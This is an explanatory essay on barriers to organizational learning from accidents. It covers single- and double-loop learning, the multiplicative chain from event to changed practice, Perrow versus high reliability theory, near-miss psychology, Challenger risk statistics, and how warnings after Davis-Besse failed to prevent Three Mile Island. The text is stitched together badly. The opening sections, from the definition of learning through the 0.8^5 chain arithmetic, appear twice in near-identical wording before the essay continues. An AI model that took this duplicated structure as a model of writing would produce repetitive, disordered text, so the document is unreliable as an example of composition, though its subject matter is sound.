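# Why organizations learn poorly from accidents: compartmentalization, secrecy, blame and rewritten histories

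## What it means for an organization to learn from an accident

An organization learns from an accident when it changes how it works after something goes wrong, in its own operations or another organization's. Airlines, hospitals, chemical companies, armed forces and nuclear plant operators all have procedures for reporting events, investigating them and recording the lessons. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face the same task. These procedures often fail, and the same kind of accident happens again. Investigators then find in the files that somebody already knew about the problem. An engineer had sent a memo, or the same valve had stuck at a sister plant the year before. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) attribute many incidents to organizations' failure to learn from earlier ones.

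### Learning as a change in practice

Safety researchers say an organization has learned from an accident only when more has changed than what individuals know. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA) for people who investigate accidents in hazardous industries, states that "analysis is not learning" and requires that the system has changed and people behave differently. By this standard, a plant that investigates a fire, writes a careful report and carries on as before has learned nothing. The guide also says people should understand the reason for the change, since a new habit without that understanding may not last when circumstances shift.

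Organizational learning is a change in what an organization does, based on what its people have understood about past events. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of the research, Levitt and March (1988) say that organizations keep such lessons in routines, by which they mean rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs about how to do the work. A routine can outlast the people who set it up. For example, a pilot still reads out a checklist item even if they have never heard of the crash that led to it.

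Individual learning differs from organizational learning. A night-shift operator may find out that a certain pump starts safely only if someone bleeds the line first. The company has learned this once it has replaced the pump or put the step into the start-up procedure, so that safe starts no longer depend on an operator who will eventually retire. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer whom ESReDA quotes, took a hard line: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." Levitt and March would not go that far, but they accept that turnover wipes out lessons that nobody has passed on. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, adds that organizations learn only through individuals who act on their behalf. An individual therefore has to learn first, and the difficulty is in getting the organization to act on what that person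 knows.

(A change can also be a change for the worse. Nothing in the definition guarantees that people drew the right lesson.)

### Kinds of learning

An organization learns by trial and error when it changes what it does because of the results of its own actions, including accidents. For example, a chemical plant overfills a tank, spills solvent across the yard, and then fits a high-level alarm. An organization learns vicariously when it changes what it does because of what happened to another organization, as when a second company reads about the spill and fits the alarm before its own tank overflows. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, notes that an organization has little time to weigh its options just after its own incident and sometimes picks a poor remedy, whereas someone else's incident leaves time to think. But ESReDA warns that a written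 account always loses some of the context, so the reader has to work out what the event would have looked like in a different plant.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a tank fills to the brim, but someone who happens to be walking past closes the valve. Drupsteen and colleagues use "incident" for both accidents and near misses because, they argue, both have similar causes, and only the defenses and people's chances to recover the situation determine which occurs. If they are right, a near miss provides much of the same information as an accident with almost none of the harm.

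The other distinction is how deep the change goes. Argyris explains it with a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heating on and off to hold that temperature. This is single-loop learning, which corrects errors without changing the goal or the policy. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting. After a leak from a corroded pipe, replacing the pipe is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning requires the plant's managers to ask why the maintenance budget let pipes corrode, and to change it.

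Most learning in organizations is single-loop, according to Argyris, and this is enough for many faults. It has difficulty when the policy itself is the cause, or when the correction would get a person or department into trouble. Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers competed bitterly and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the rivalry. A year later, some errors had gone, but the harder ones had moved inside the new system, where they were more difficult to see. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that the system had not reduced it.

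### The chain from event to changed practice

Between an event and a change in practice lie several steps, and researchers cut the sequence up in different ways. Jacobsson (2011), in *Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents*, works with five steps. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, has seven stages. Drupsteen and colleagues have eleven steps in four stages. The content is much the same, and six links will do:

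1. Someone notices the event.
2. That person reports it.
3. Somebody analyzes it and finds the causes.
4. The finding reaches the people who can use it.
5. Those people act on it.
6. Someone checks that the action took place and that it worked.

Each link can work only on what the previous one delivers. Nobody can analyze an event that nobody reported. This means that the success rates multiply. Suppose each of the first five links, from noticing to acting, works 80% of the time. The share of lessons that ends in a changed practice is then

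$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or about a third, if the links succeed or fail independently of each other, which is a simplification (an explosion that made the evening news will get through every link more easily than a blown fuse). None of the five departments involved would look bad in an audit, and two thirds of the lessons are gone. If the sixth link also works 80% of the time, the organization ends up with a changed practice that someone has verified in only 26% of cases. To get 80% of the lessons through five links, each link would have to work nearly 96% of the time.

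One bad link can do as much damage as five mediocre ones. If four links work 95% of the time and reporting works 40% of the time, the result is again about 33%, but the remedy is different. In this second organization, raising the reporting rate to 80% doubles the yield, while a better analysis department could add only a couple of percentage points. It is therefore worth finding out where the losses occur before spending money to reduce them.

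The 33% is not a measurement, and it depends on the number of stages, which is partly a matter of taste. If each stage passes on 80% of the lessons, four stages would deliver 41% of them and eleven would deliver about 9%.

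## What it means for an organization to learn from an accident

An organization learns from an accident when it changes how it works in response to what went wrong, whether in its own operations or somebody else's. Airlines, hospitals, chemical companies, armed forces and nuclear plant operators all have procedures for reporting events, investigating them and recording the lessons. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face the same task. These procedures often fail. The same kind of accident happens again, and investigators find in the files that somebody already knew about the problem. An engineer had sent a memo, or the same valve had stuck at a sister plant the year before. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) attributes many incidents to organizations' failure to learn from earlier ones.

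### Learning as a change in practice

Safety researchers require more than individual learning before they say that an organization has learned from an accident. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by the European Safety, Reliability and Data Association (ESReDA) for people who investigate accidents in hazardous industries, states that "Analysis is not learning." Its test is whether the system has changed and people behave differently. A plant that investigates a fire, writes a careful report and carries on as before has learned nothing. The guide also says that people should understand the reason for the change, since a new habit may not last without that understanding when circumstances change.

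Organizational learning is a change in what an organization does, based on what its people have understood about past events. In their research review *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) write that organizations keep these lessons in routines, by which they mean rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs about how to do the work. A routine can outlast the people who set it up, so a pilot can read out a checklist item without ever having heard of the crash that led to it.

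An individual can learn something without the organization learning it. Suppose a night-shift operator finds out that a certain pump starts safely only if someone bleeds the line first. The company has learned this once it has replaced the pump or put the step into the start-up procedure, so that the lesson remains after the operator retires. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer whom ESReDA quotes, took a stronger view: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." Levitt and March would not go that far, but they accept that turnover wipes out lessons that nobody has passed on. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, adds that organizations learn through individuals who act on their behalf. Someone therefore has to learn the lesson first, and the trouble comes afterward, when it has to be passed on or built into equipment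 and procedures.

(A change can also be a change for the worse. Nothing in the definition guarantees that people drew the right lesson.)

### Kinds of learning

An organization learns by trial and error when it changes what it does because of the results of its own actions, including accidents. For example, a chemical plant overfills a tank, spills solvent across the yard, and then fits a high-level alarm. An organization learns vicariously when it changes what it does because of what happened to another organization, as when a second company reads about the spill and fits the alarm before its own tank overflows. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, learning from someone else's incident also leaves time to think, whereas an organization that has just had its own incident has little time to weigh its options and sometimes picks a poor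 remedy. But ESReDA warns that any description of an event loses some of the context, so readers have to work out for themselves what the event would have looked like in their own plant.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a tank fills to the brim, but someone who happens to be walking past closes the valve. Drupsteen and colleagues use "incident" for both accidents and near misses because, they argue, the two have similar causes, and only the defenses and the chances of recovery determine which one occurs. If they are right, an organization can learn from a near miss much of what it could learn from an accident, with almost none of the harm.

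Another distinction is how deep the change goes. Argyris uses the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning the heating on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, which corrects errors without changing the goal or the policy. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting. After a corroded pipe leaks, replacing it is single-loop learning, while asking why the maintenance budget let pipes corrode, and then changing the budget, is double-loop learning.

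Most learning in organizations is single-loop, according to Argyris, and for many faults that is enough. It runs into difficulty when the policy itself is the cause, or when the correction would get a person or department into trouble. Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the rivalry. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones had moved inside the new system, where they were more difficult to see. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry itself now admitted that the system had not reduced it.

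### The chain from event to changed practice

Between an event and a change in practice lie several steps, and researchers cut the sequence up in different ways. Jacobsson (2011), in *Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents*, works with five steps. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, has seven stages, and Drupsteen and colleagues have eleven steps. For present purposes six links will do:

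1. Someone notices the event.
2. That person reports it.
3. Somebody analyzes it and finds the causes.
4. The finding reaches the people who can use it.
5. Those people act on it.
6. Someone checks that the action took place and that it worked.

Each link can work only on what the previous one delivers. Nobody can analyze an event that nobody reported. This means that the success rates multiply. Suppose each of the first five links, from noticing to acting, works 80% of the time. The share of lessons that ends in a changed practice is then

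$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or about a third, if the links succeed or fail independently of each other, which is a simplification (an explosion that made the evening news will get through every link more easily than a blown fuse). None of the people responsible for a link would look especially bad in an audit, and two thirds of the lessons are gone. If the sixth link also works 80% of the time, only 26% of the lessons end in a change that someone has checked. To get 80% of the lessons through five links, each link would have to work nearly 96% of the time.

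One bad link can do the same damage as five mediocre ones. If four links work 95% of the time and reporting works only 40% of the time, the result is again about 33%. The remedy is different, though, because raising the reporting rate to 80% would double the yield, while perfect analysis would add less than two percentage points. It is therefore useful to find out where the losses occur before spending money to reduce them.

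The 33% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It also depends on how many stages the chain is divided into. At 80% each, four stages would deliver 41% of the lessons and eleven would deliver about 9%.

Two studies have tried to find which stages of learning are weakest in real companies. Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the success rates of successive stages, much as above, but took the rates from a survey of Dutch safety professionals that produced 303 usable answers. They found that the companies used a limited part of what they could have learned, and that the greatest losses came in the evaluation stage, where someone should check whether the remedy worked. These results rest on opinions, and the respondents were partly judging their own work. Jacobsson instead scored how six Swedish process companies had handled the incidents recorded in their databases. The companies differed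 a lot, but analysis and follow-up were often weak. Two quite different methods therefore both found weakness in the last stages. A company that never checks its remedies can't tell which ones worked, and will presumably go on believing in all of them.

### Why trial and error is not enough

For ordinary production, trial and error works very well. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and the Second World War, in which the labor cost of the *n*th airframe roughly followed

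$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a},$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first airframe and $a$ is a constant. With $a = 0.32$, to take a convenient value, every doubling of the number built cuts the labor cost per airframe by a fifth. Mistakes are frequent here and most of them are cheap. An error on the fortieth airframe costs some hours of rework and teaches the crew something for the forty-first.

A reactor operator has no such series to learn from. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), argued that in some organizations an error can do more harm than its lesson is worth. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an accident does $10 billion of damage and teaches a fix that lowers the risk of another like it from 1% a year to 0.5%. The fix then saves an average of $50 million a year, so it would take 200 years to make up for the damage. It would be foolish to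 waste the lesson once the accident has happened, but no one can sensibly plan to learn this way.

The remaining ways to learn are from near misses, other organizations' accidents, and simulated failures. The first two require people to share what they know. A near miss may have only one witness, who has to report it, and information about another company's accident has to get from that company to this one. Hazardous industries therefore depend more than others on people sharing knowledge, and anything that prevents it does more harm there.

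### Two theories of accidents

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) names two prominent schools of thought on the organizational side of safety, which differ on how much learning can achieve in such industries at best.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because the added parts make the system more complex. Learning has a modest role on this view, because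 a company can fix the combination of failures that caused its last accident, but the next accident will probably come from a different combination.

High reliability theory, the more hopeful school, holds that well-designed and well-run organizations can operate hazardous systems almost without serious accidents. An organization can make up for its members' weaknesses, for example by having two people check the same thing. The essay *High reliability organizations* lists the conditions that researchers of this school found in a small number of organizations with hazardous operations: leaders put safety first, people and equipment have backup, those closest to a danger have authority to act, staff train continually, and the organization learns from accidents and near misses. The last condition offers a way to test the theory, because if organizations regularly fail to learn, one of the conditions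 for high reliability is missing.

Scott Sagan made that test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the book that moved barriers to learning to the center of the debate. Sagan, a political scientist, went through formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons and found a history of close calls. He concluded that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that cover-ups and political maneuvering had limited what anyone learned from the dangerous incidents. *Limits of safety* (1995), his conference summary of the research, names complexity and tight coupling, as Perrow had, and adds that the parochial interests of an organization's members constrain learning from accidents and near-accidents. ESReDA quotes Sagan's remark that "the politics of blame" make learning very difficult, just where the harm from accidents makes it most important. Other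 researchers dispute how far the argument applies beyond nuclear weapons.

### The barriers

The barriers interrupt learning at different steps, but people easily confuse them because from outside each looks like a case of one person knowing something that another didn't.

Compartmentalization is a deliberate rule that people may know only what their own task requires. Structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, has a similar effect, but nobody means to hide anything. Information gets lost as it passes through the division of labor, hierarchy and specialization. Structural secrecy is harder to remove, because an organization can lift a rule but can hardly do without specialists. Both barriers keep findings from the people who can use them. So does inter-firm secrecy, in which one organization withholds accident information from others that run the same risk.

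Blame affects an earlier step, reporting. It means holding a person or unit at fault for an event and penalizing them. The usual counter-policy is a just culture, which protects people who report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. Reconstruction of history means shaping the official account of an event to suit the interests of those who give it. It mostly damages the analysis. Unlike the other barriers, it allows an account to reach other people, who then believe they know what happened and have little reason to ask.

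| Barrier | Who holds the knowledge | Who lacks it | Why it does not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalization | The unit whose task requires it | Other units of the same organization | A rule forbids sharing it |
| Structural secrecy | Specialists and staff close to the work | Managers and other departments | It gets lost between levels and specialties, without intent |
| Inter-firm secrecy | The organization that had the accident | Others that run the same risk | The holder fears lawsuits or loss of a competitive position |
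| Blame | The person who made or saw the mistake | Supervisors and investigators | Reporting it may bring a penalty |
| Reconstruction of history | Those who took part or control the records | Anyone who relies on the official account | It moves only in a version that suits those who give it |

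## Why rare accidents and near misses are hard to interpret

Even without these barriers, if everyone reported every event and every competitor opened its files, a company would have trouble learning from serious accidents because it would have so few to study. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organizations interpret history from such infrequent events. A firm may have only one serious accident to learn from, or none, in which case it has to rely on events that nearly happened or that somebody imagined.

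If a company had too little evidence to interpret a warning before an accident, more openness would have helped only to the extent that others had evidence to add. The company can still easily look secretive afterwards, because it did nothing and the warning in its files now seems obvious.

### What a clean record shows

A run of years without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose that each flight of a rocket fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ flights in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would give so good a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

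$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Flights without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 87 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Those 24 flights were compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300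 years and expect to lose only one.

The flight record could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' estimate a 56% chance after the 24 flights. To show at the usual 5% significance level that the rate was as low as 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

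The loss of the twenty-fifth flight settled the question. That loss was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers' figure was right as if the managers' figure was, so the same person should now have put the chance that the managers' figure was right at about one in 800. A rare accident is therefore strong evidence of how dangerous a system is, but much weaker evidence of the cause, because dozens of circumstances might have contributed to the one outcome.

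Before the accident, a better estimate of the Shuttle's failure rate had to come from other rockets. Feynman cited a range safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might get the rate a little below 1 in 100. Including other rockets makes the sample much larger, but someone has to judge which ones resemble the Shuttle, because the data don't show this.

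After Challenger, NASA flew 87 more missions before it lost Columbia in 2003, and even that longer run was compatible with a failure rate of 3.4%. In all, it lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. NASA's estimates had come close to this by the end of the program. In the Space.com article *Risky Business*, the astronaut John Grunsfeld said that before the 2009 Hubble repair flight he received odds of 1 in 70 of not returning. Debris from a Chinese anti-satellite test then raised the estimated risk to 1 in 65.

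(The formula also flatters the operator, since it assumes that all the flights are alike. Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any Shuttle before it, so the earlier flights were not really a sample of the conditions it met.)

The probability of failures that nobody has seen yet is harder to estimate than the rate of one known kind. The "missing mass" is the combined probability of every outcome that has not appeared in the sample. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate it to within a fixed percentage of its true value without assuming something about the shape of the distribution. A plant's incident log therefore cannot by itself supply the probability of the new combinations of failures that Perrow expected. Analysts also need a model, and two competent analysts can have different models.

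### Getting more out of one event

March and colleagues review two strategies for organizations that have few accidents to learn from. An organization can experience each event more richly, or it can simulate experience it never had.

Experiencing an event more richly means treating one accident as a source of many observations. Investigators record what each shift saw and which alternatives the designers rejected, and they ask people from different trades to explain the same facts. March and colleagues list seeking several interpretations as one way to make the lessons more valid. However, this can make it harder for an organization's members to agree on what happened, and without agreement they will not act together. An organization that settles early on one story gets agreement, but the story may be wrong.

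Hindsight is also a problem for anyone who studies a single case closely. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, a study of American nuclear plants, list the warnings that came before several famous accidents. Plants in Ohio and Switzerland had already had the same sequence of events as Three Mile Island. An internal examination of the Bhopal pesticide plant in India had found 50 defects and labeled them all minor. Marcus and Nichols add that people at work have to pick the true signals out of an enormous amount of information. A list of only the warnings hides that difficulty and makes the managers look blind.

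The missing comparison is with plants that had warnings and no accident. Suppose that 95% of plants have an alarming memo somewhere in the files in any given year. Investigators will then find one after nearly every accident, and the memo will have been almost useless as a predictor. A warning is informative only if it is more common before accidents than at other times, and nobody can work that out from the accident files alone. (The Ohio and Swiss events are better evidence than a memo, because there the same sequence had actually happened.)

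Simulation makes up for the shortage of cases. Engineers can fail a simulated valve ten thousand times, and a crew can practice an emergency that has never occurred. But a model contains only the failures its builders thought of or allowed for, so simulation works better for known parts that might fail in known ways than for the surprises Perrow had in mind.

### Two readings of a near miss

Near misses seem an obvious way around the scarcity of accidents because they are much more common. Barach and Small (2000), who reviewed reporting systems for lessons medicine could use, count this as an advantage because it allows quantitative analysis. They add that near misses show how people recovered.

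Marcus and Nichols collect figures on "significant events" at nuclear plants, which include complicated shutdowns and the degradation of important safety equipment. The worst tenth of plants averaged 2.7 a year and the best tenth 0.23. If such events arrive at random, a plant with the first rate has a 7% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 79% for a plant with the second. One year of counting these events is therefore enough to tell the two plants apart fairly well, whereas comparing their meltdown rates would take centuries.

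Counting near misses is useful only if they share causes with accidents, as Drupsteen and colleagues assume. Marcus and Nichols cite Heinrich's well-known estimate that a manufacturing plant had 300 incidents without injury for every 29 minor injuries and 1 incident with serious consequences. Halving the number of incidents without injury may also halve the number of serious ones when both are falls from ladders, but having fewer people trip on the stairs at a reactor would not make a meltdown any less likely.

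Even when an organization counts the right events, people can interpret each one in opposite ways. March and colleagues point out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that there was a danger and that pilots can deal with it. One person may conclude that the defenses work, and another that they nearly failed.

NASA had this choice with the Shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and on several flights before Challenger's last one hot gas had eroded them. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Feynman reported that NASA took this for a safety factor of three. He objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody understood it. (Why the engineers' own worries did not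 stop the launch is a separate matter, which has to do with how information traveled inside NASA and its contractor.)

The choice between the readings should depend on what prevented the accident and how often it has done so before. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics makes part of this distinction in its counts of near midair collisions. In a critical near collision, only chance kept the aircraft apart, usually by less than 100 feet. In the next category, the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. In the mildest, a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did. Critical near collisions are no evidence that the defenses work, but events in the second category are some evidence, since a pilot did see the other aircraft in time.

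Suppose that a chemical plant has three runaway reactions in a year and an emergency relief valve stops each of them. By the upper-bound formula, three successes out of three are compatible with a valve that fails up to 63% of the time. The plant has learned very little about its valve but quite a lot about its reactor, which now seems to run away about three times a year. At that rate, even if the valve fails only one time in ten, the plant can expect an accident roughly every three years. After 300 successes, the bound on the valve's failure rate would fall to 1%, and the plant would have some reason to trust the valve.

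### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, tested whether people see a near miss as a success or a failure. In the first study of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

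Later experiments tested how near misses affect people's next decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on earlier failures, but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley also had students operate a simulated rover day by day, with payoffs and access to estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk from the risk people feel. In their account, people count a near miss as a success, so they feel less risk even though the calculated risk hasn't changed.

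Participants who became much bolder after a few safe trips were probably overreacting. Those trips were some reason to lower an estimate of the risk of wheel damage, which may have been too pessimistic, but they were weak evidence. If the true risk of damage were 25% per trip (an invented figure), three safe trips in a row would still happen 42% of the time.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) later repeated the effect with other hazards and also found a way to reverse it. The paper uses "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and its scenarios involve hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People underestimated the danger and took more risk when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The wording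 of an incident report may therefore matter a good deal, and the person who writes it often has a stake in how it reads.

To explain why people so easily find near misses reassuring, Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Tinsley as saying that people like to credit their own control for past events to protect their egos. Two of the three researchers behind the 2012 paper also ran the original experiments, so it is not an independent replication. The experiments also tested individuals, mostly with short scenarios. A real oil company has regulators, as well as engineers whose job is to look for risks, and these people may either correct the error or share it.

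Some research on repeated choices suggests that people can underrate a rare danger even right after it happens. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a model in which people choose whatever turned out best in the most similar past situations. In its example, a player is about to make the 64th choice in a game with a rare loss. If the loss has just occurred, fewer than 5 earlier situations look similar. If it has not occurred in the last three rounds, about 44 do. Assuming, for illustration, a 5% chance of loss per round, a sample of 5 contains no loss 77% of the time, while a sample of 44 contains none only about 10% of the time. A player who has just had a loss may therefore find only good results in similar past situations. A plant manager after a fire has more to consider than a player in a laboratory, so the same effect is only a possibility there.

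### Superstitious learning

Superstitious learning means crediting a practice with a result it did not cause. Levitt and March use the term for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how action and outcome are linked. The word recalls an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who fed hungry pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Most of the birds began repeating a movement, such as turning in circles, as if it brought the food.

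Rare accidents make this kind of mistake easy. Suppose a plant with a 1% risk of a serious accident each year adopts a new safety program. The plant has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one if the program does nothing, and a 90% chance if the program halves the risk. In either case, the managers will most likely see no serious accidents in that time and conclude that the program worked.

The same thing happens with cuts. If the plant halves its maintenance and doubles its risk to 2% a year, it still has a 90% chance of five years without an accident. By then the saving has appeared in five annual accounts, and people will say that the old maintenance budget was wasteful. Marcus and Nichols similarly argue that feedback may be weaker and more ambiguous near the limit of safety than near the limits of economics. They list a cut in quality control staff at NASA's Marshall center, from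 615 to 88, among the circumstances that preceded Challenger. Nobody could have told from a couple of dozen successful launches whether the cut was safe.

More data of the right kind would reduce these errors, as would routinely asking how likely the same record would have been without the program or with the old budget. But there will never be enough data on the rarest accidents, so several explanations will continue to fit the facts. In a hospital case that Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) summarize in *The gift of failure*, different departments drew different lessons from one serious incident, and separate groups had decided on corrective actions before the official investigation began. When the evidence fits several causes, people with an interest in the answer can choose the one that suits them without hiding or falsifying anything.

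## Knowledge that stays inside one part of the organization

Sometimes a person in an organization correctly interprets good evidence of a danger, but the people who could act on it work in another department. The knowledge stays where it is either because a rule keeps it there, which is called compartmentalization, or because of how the organization divides its work, which is called structural secrecy.

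The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was strictly compartmentalized. Richard Feynman, who worked on it, described one result in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee purified uranium without knowing what it was for. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount of purified uranium can start a chain reaction in solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found plans to store the plant's purified uranium in solution. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the material behaved. By his account, the officer in charge thought for five minutes and let him explain.

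Structural secrecy keeps information from people even though no officer or rule withholds it. Suppose an engineer writes a 40-page report on a pump and mentions on page 31 that she can't explain some of the vibration. Her manager writes a one-page summary that omits this, and the plant director gets a list of 60 pumps with a green mark beside this one. Everyone who shortened the material did so honestly. The director trained as an accountant, so even if he read page 31, he might not see why the vibration matters.

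The two barriers differ in what keeps the engineer from phoning the director. In a compartmentalized organization, she would be breaking a rule. Under structural secrecy, she is free to call but may have no reason to, because she doesn't know that the director is about to order 20 more of these pumps.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

A similar incident occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock and Wilcox (B&W) had supplied the reactors at both plants.

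In these reactors, water carries heat away from the core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds the pressure steady, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. A relief valve on the tank opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again afterward. Operators had no gauge for the water above the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This usually works, but if the relief valve sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure falls until water elsewhere in the system boils. The new steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge shows a rising level while the reactor is losing water.

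On September 24, 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor, causing a leak. The operators relied on the rising water level and cut back the high-pressure pumps that supply emergency cooling water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, someone closed a second valve behind it, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that several people had understood the danger well before the accident. The table shows what happened to their warnings at B&W, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company.

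| Date | Who saw the problem | Who had to act | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Joseph Kelly, an engineer at B&W | B&W's service department, which dealt with customers | The department replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly |
| January 1978 | An NRC official | The NRC | The NRC did not notify the power companies |
| February 1978 | Bert Dunn, who ran B&W's analysis of emergency cooling | James Taylor in B&W's licensing department, and the service department | The service department had a technical objection and sent nothing out |
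| April 1978 | A TVA engineer | B&W | B&W took nine months to answer and did not tell its customers |
| August 1978 | Donald Hallman in B&W's service department | Bruce Karrasch, whose B&W unit dealt with the plant as a whole | Hallman had no resolution by the time of the accident |

The knowledge B&W needed was split between its departments. Nobody forbade Kelly or Dunn to write or destroyed what they wrote. Dunn wrote bluntly that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Kelly's one reply came from a colleague in the service department, who pointed out that the operators had done what they were trained to do. That training was based on the assumption that pressure and water level would fall together in a leak, and Davis-Besse had just shown that they might not. Hallman's objection was more serious. He feared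 that Dunn's instructions could make operators fill the whole system with water, leaving no steam to absorb a surge in pressure. This was a fair question for Karrasch's unit, but Karrasch thought it was routine and passed it to his staff. Nearly eight months went by.

On March 28, 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. They saw the pressurizer level rise and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and severe damage followed. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced the cooling.

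In the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, a man who had been on shift at Davis-Besse during the first event recalled that he could not stop wondering, "Why didn't they know?"

### Whether the memo would have been enough

In July 1979 John Ahearne, one of the NRC's commissioners, asked his staff whether the accident would have been prevented if B&W's analysis had reached the NRC or the plant's operator in time. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC office in charge of reactors, replied the following January. In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, Denton (1980) gave an answer of roughly yes, which he called highly subjective. He thought that with a document as explicit as Dunn's memo, the NRC would have told plants to warn operators against shutting off the pumps too early, and that a year would have been long enough to do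 so. He thought the NRC would not have corrected the operators' other errors, such as their failure to close the second valve, because the memo did not deal with them.

Denton's answer also depended on who sent the information. The NRC would have given high priority to a formal report from B&W or a power company, but the same facts from anyone else would have had to wait. According to earlier drafts of his reply in the file, the NRC would have acted too slowly to prevent the accident unless B&W or a power company had endorsed the information. In the version he signed, clear information from any source would probably have been enough, given about a year.

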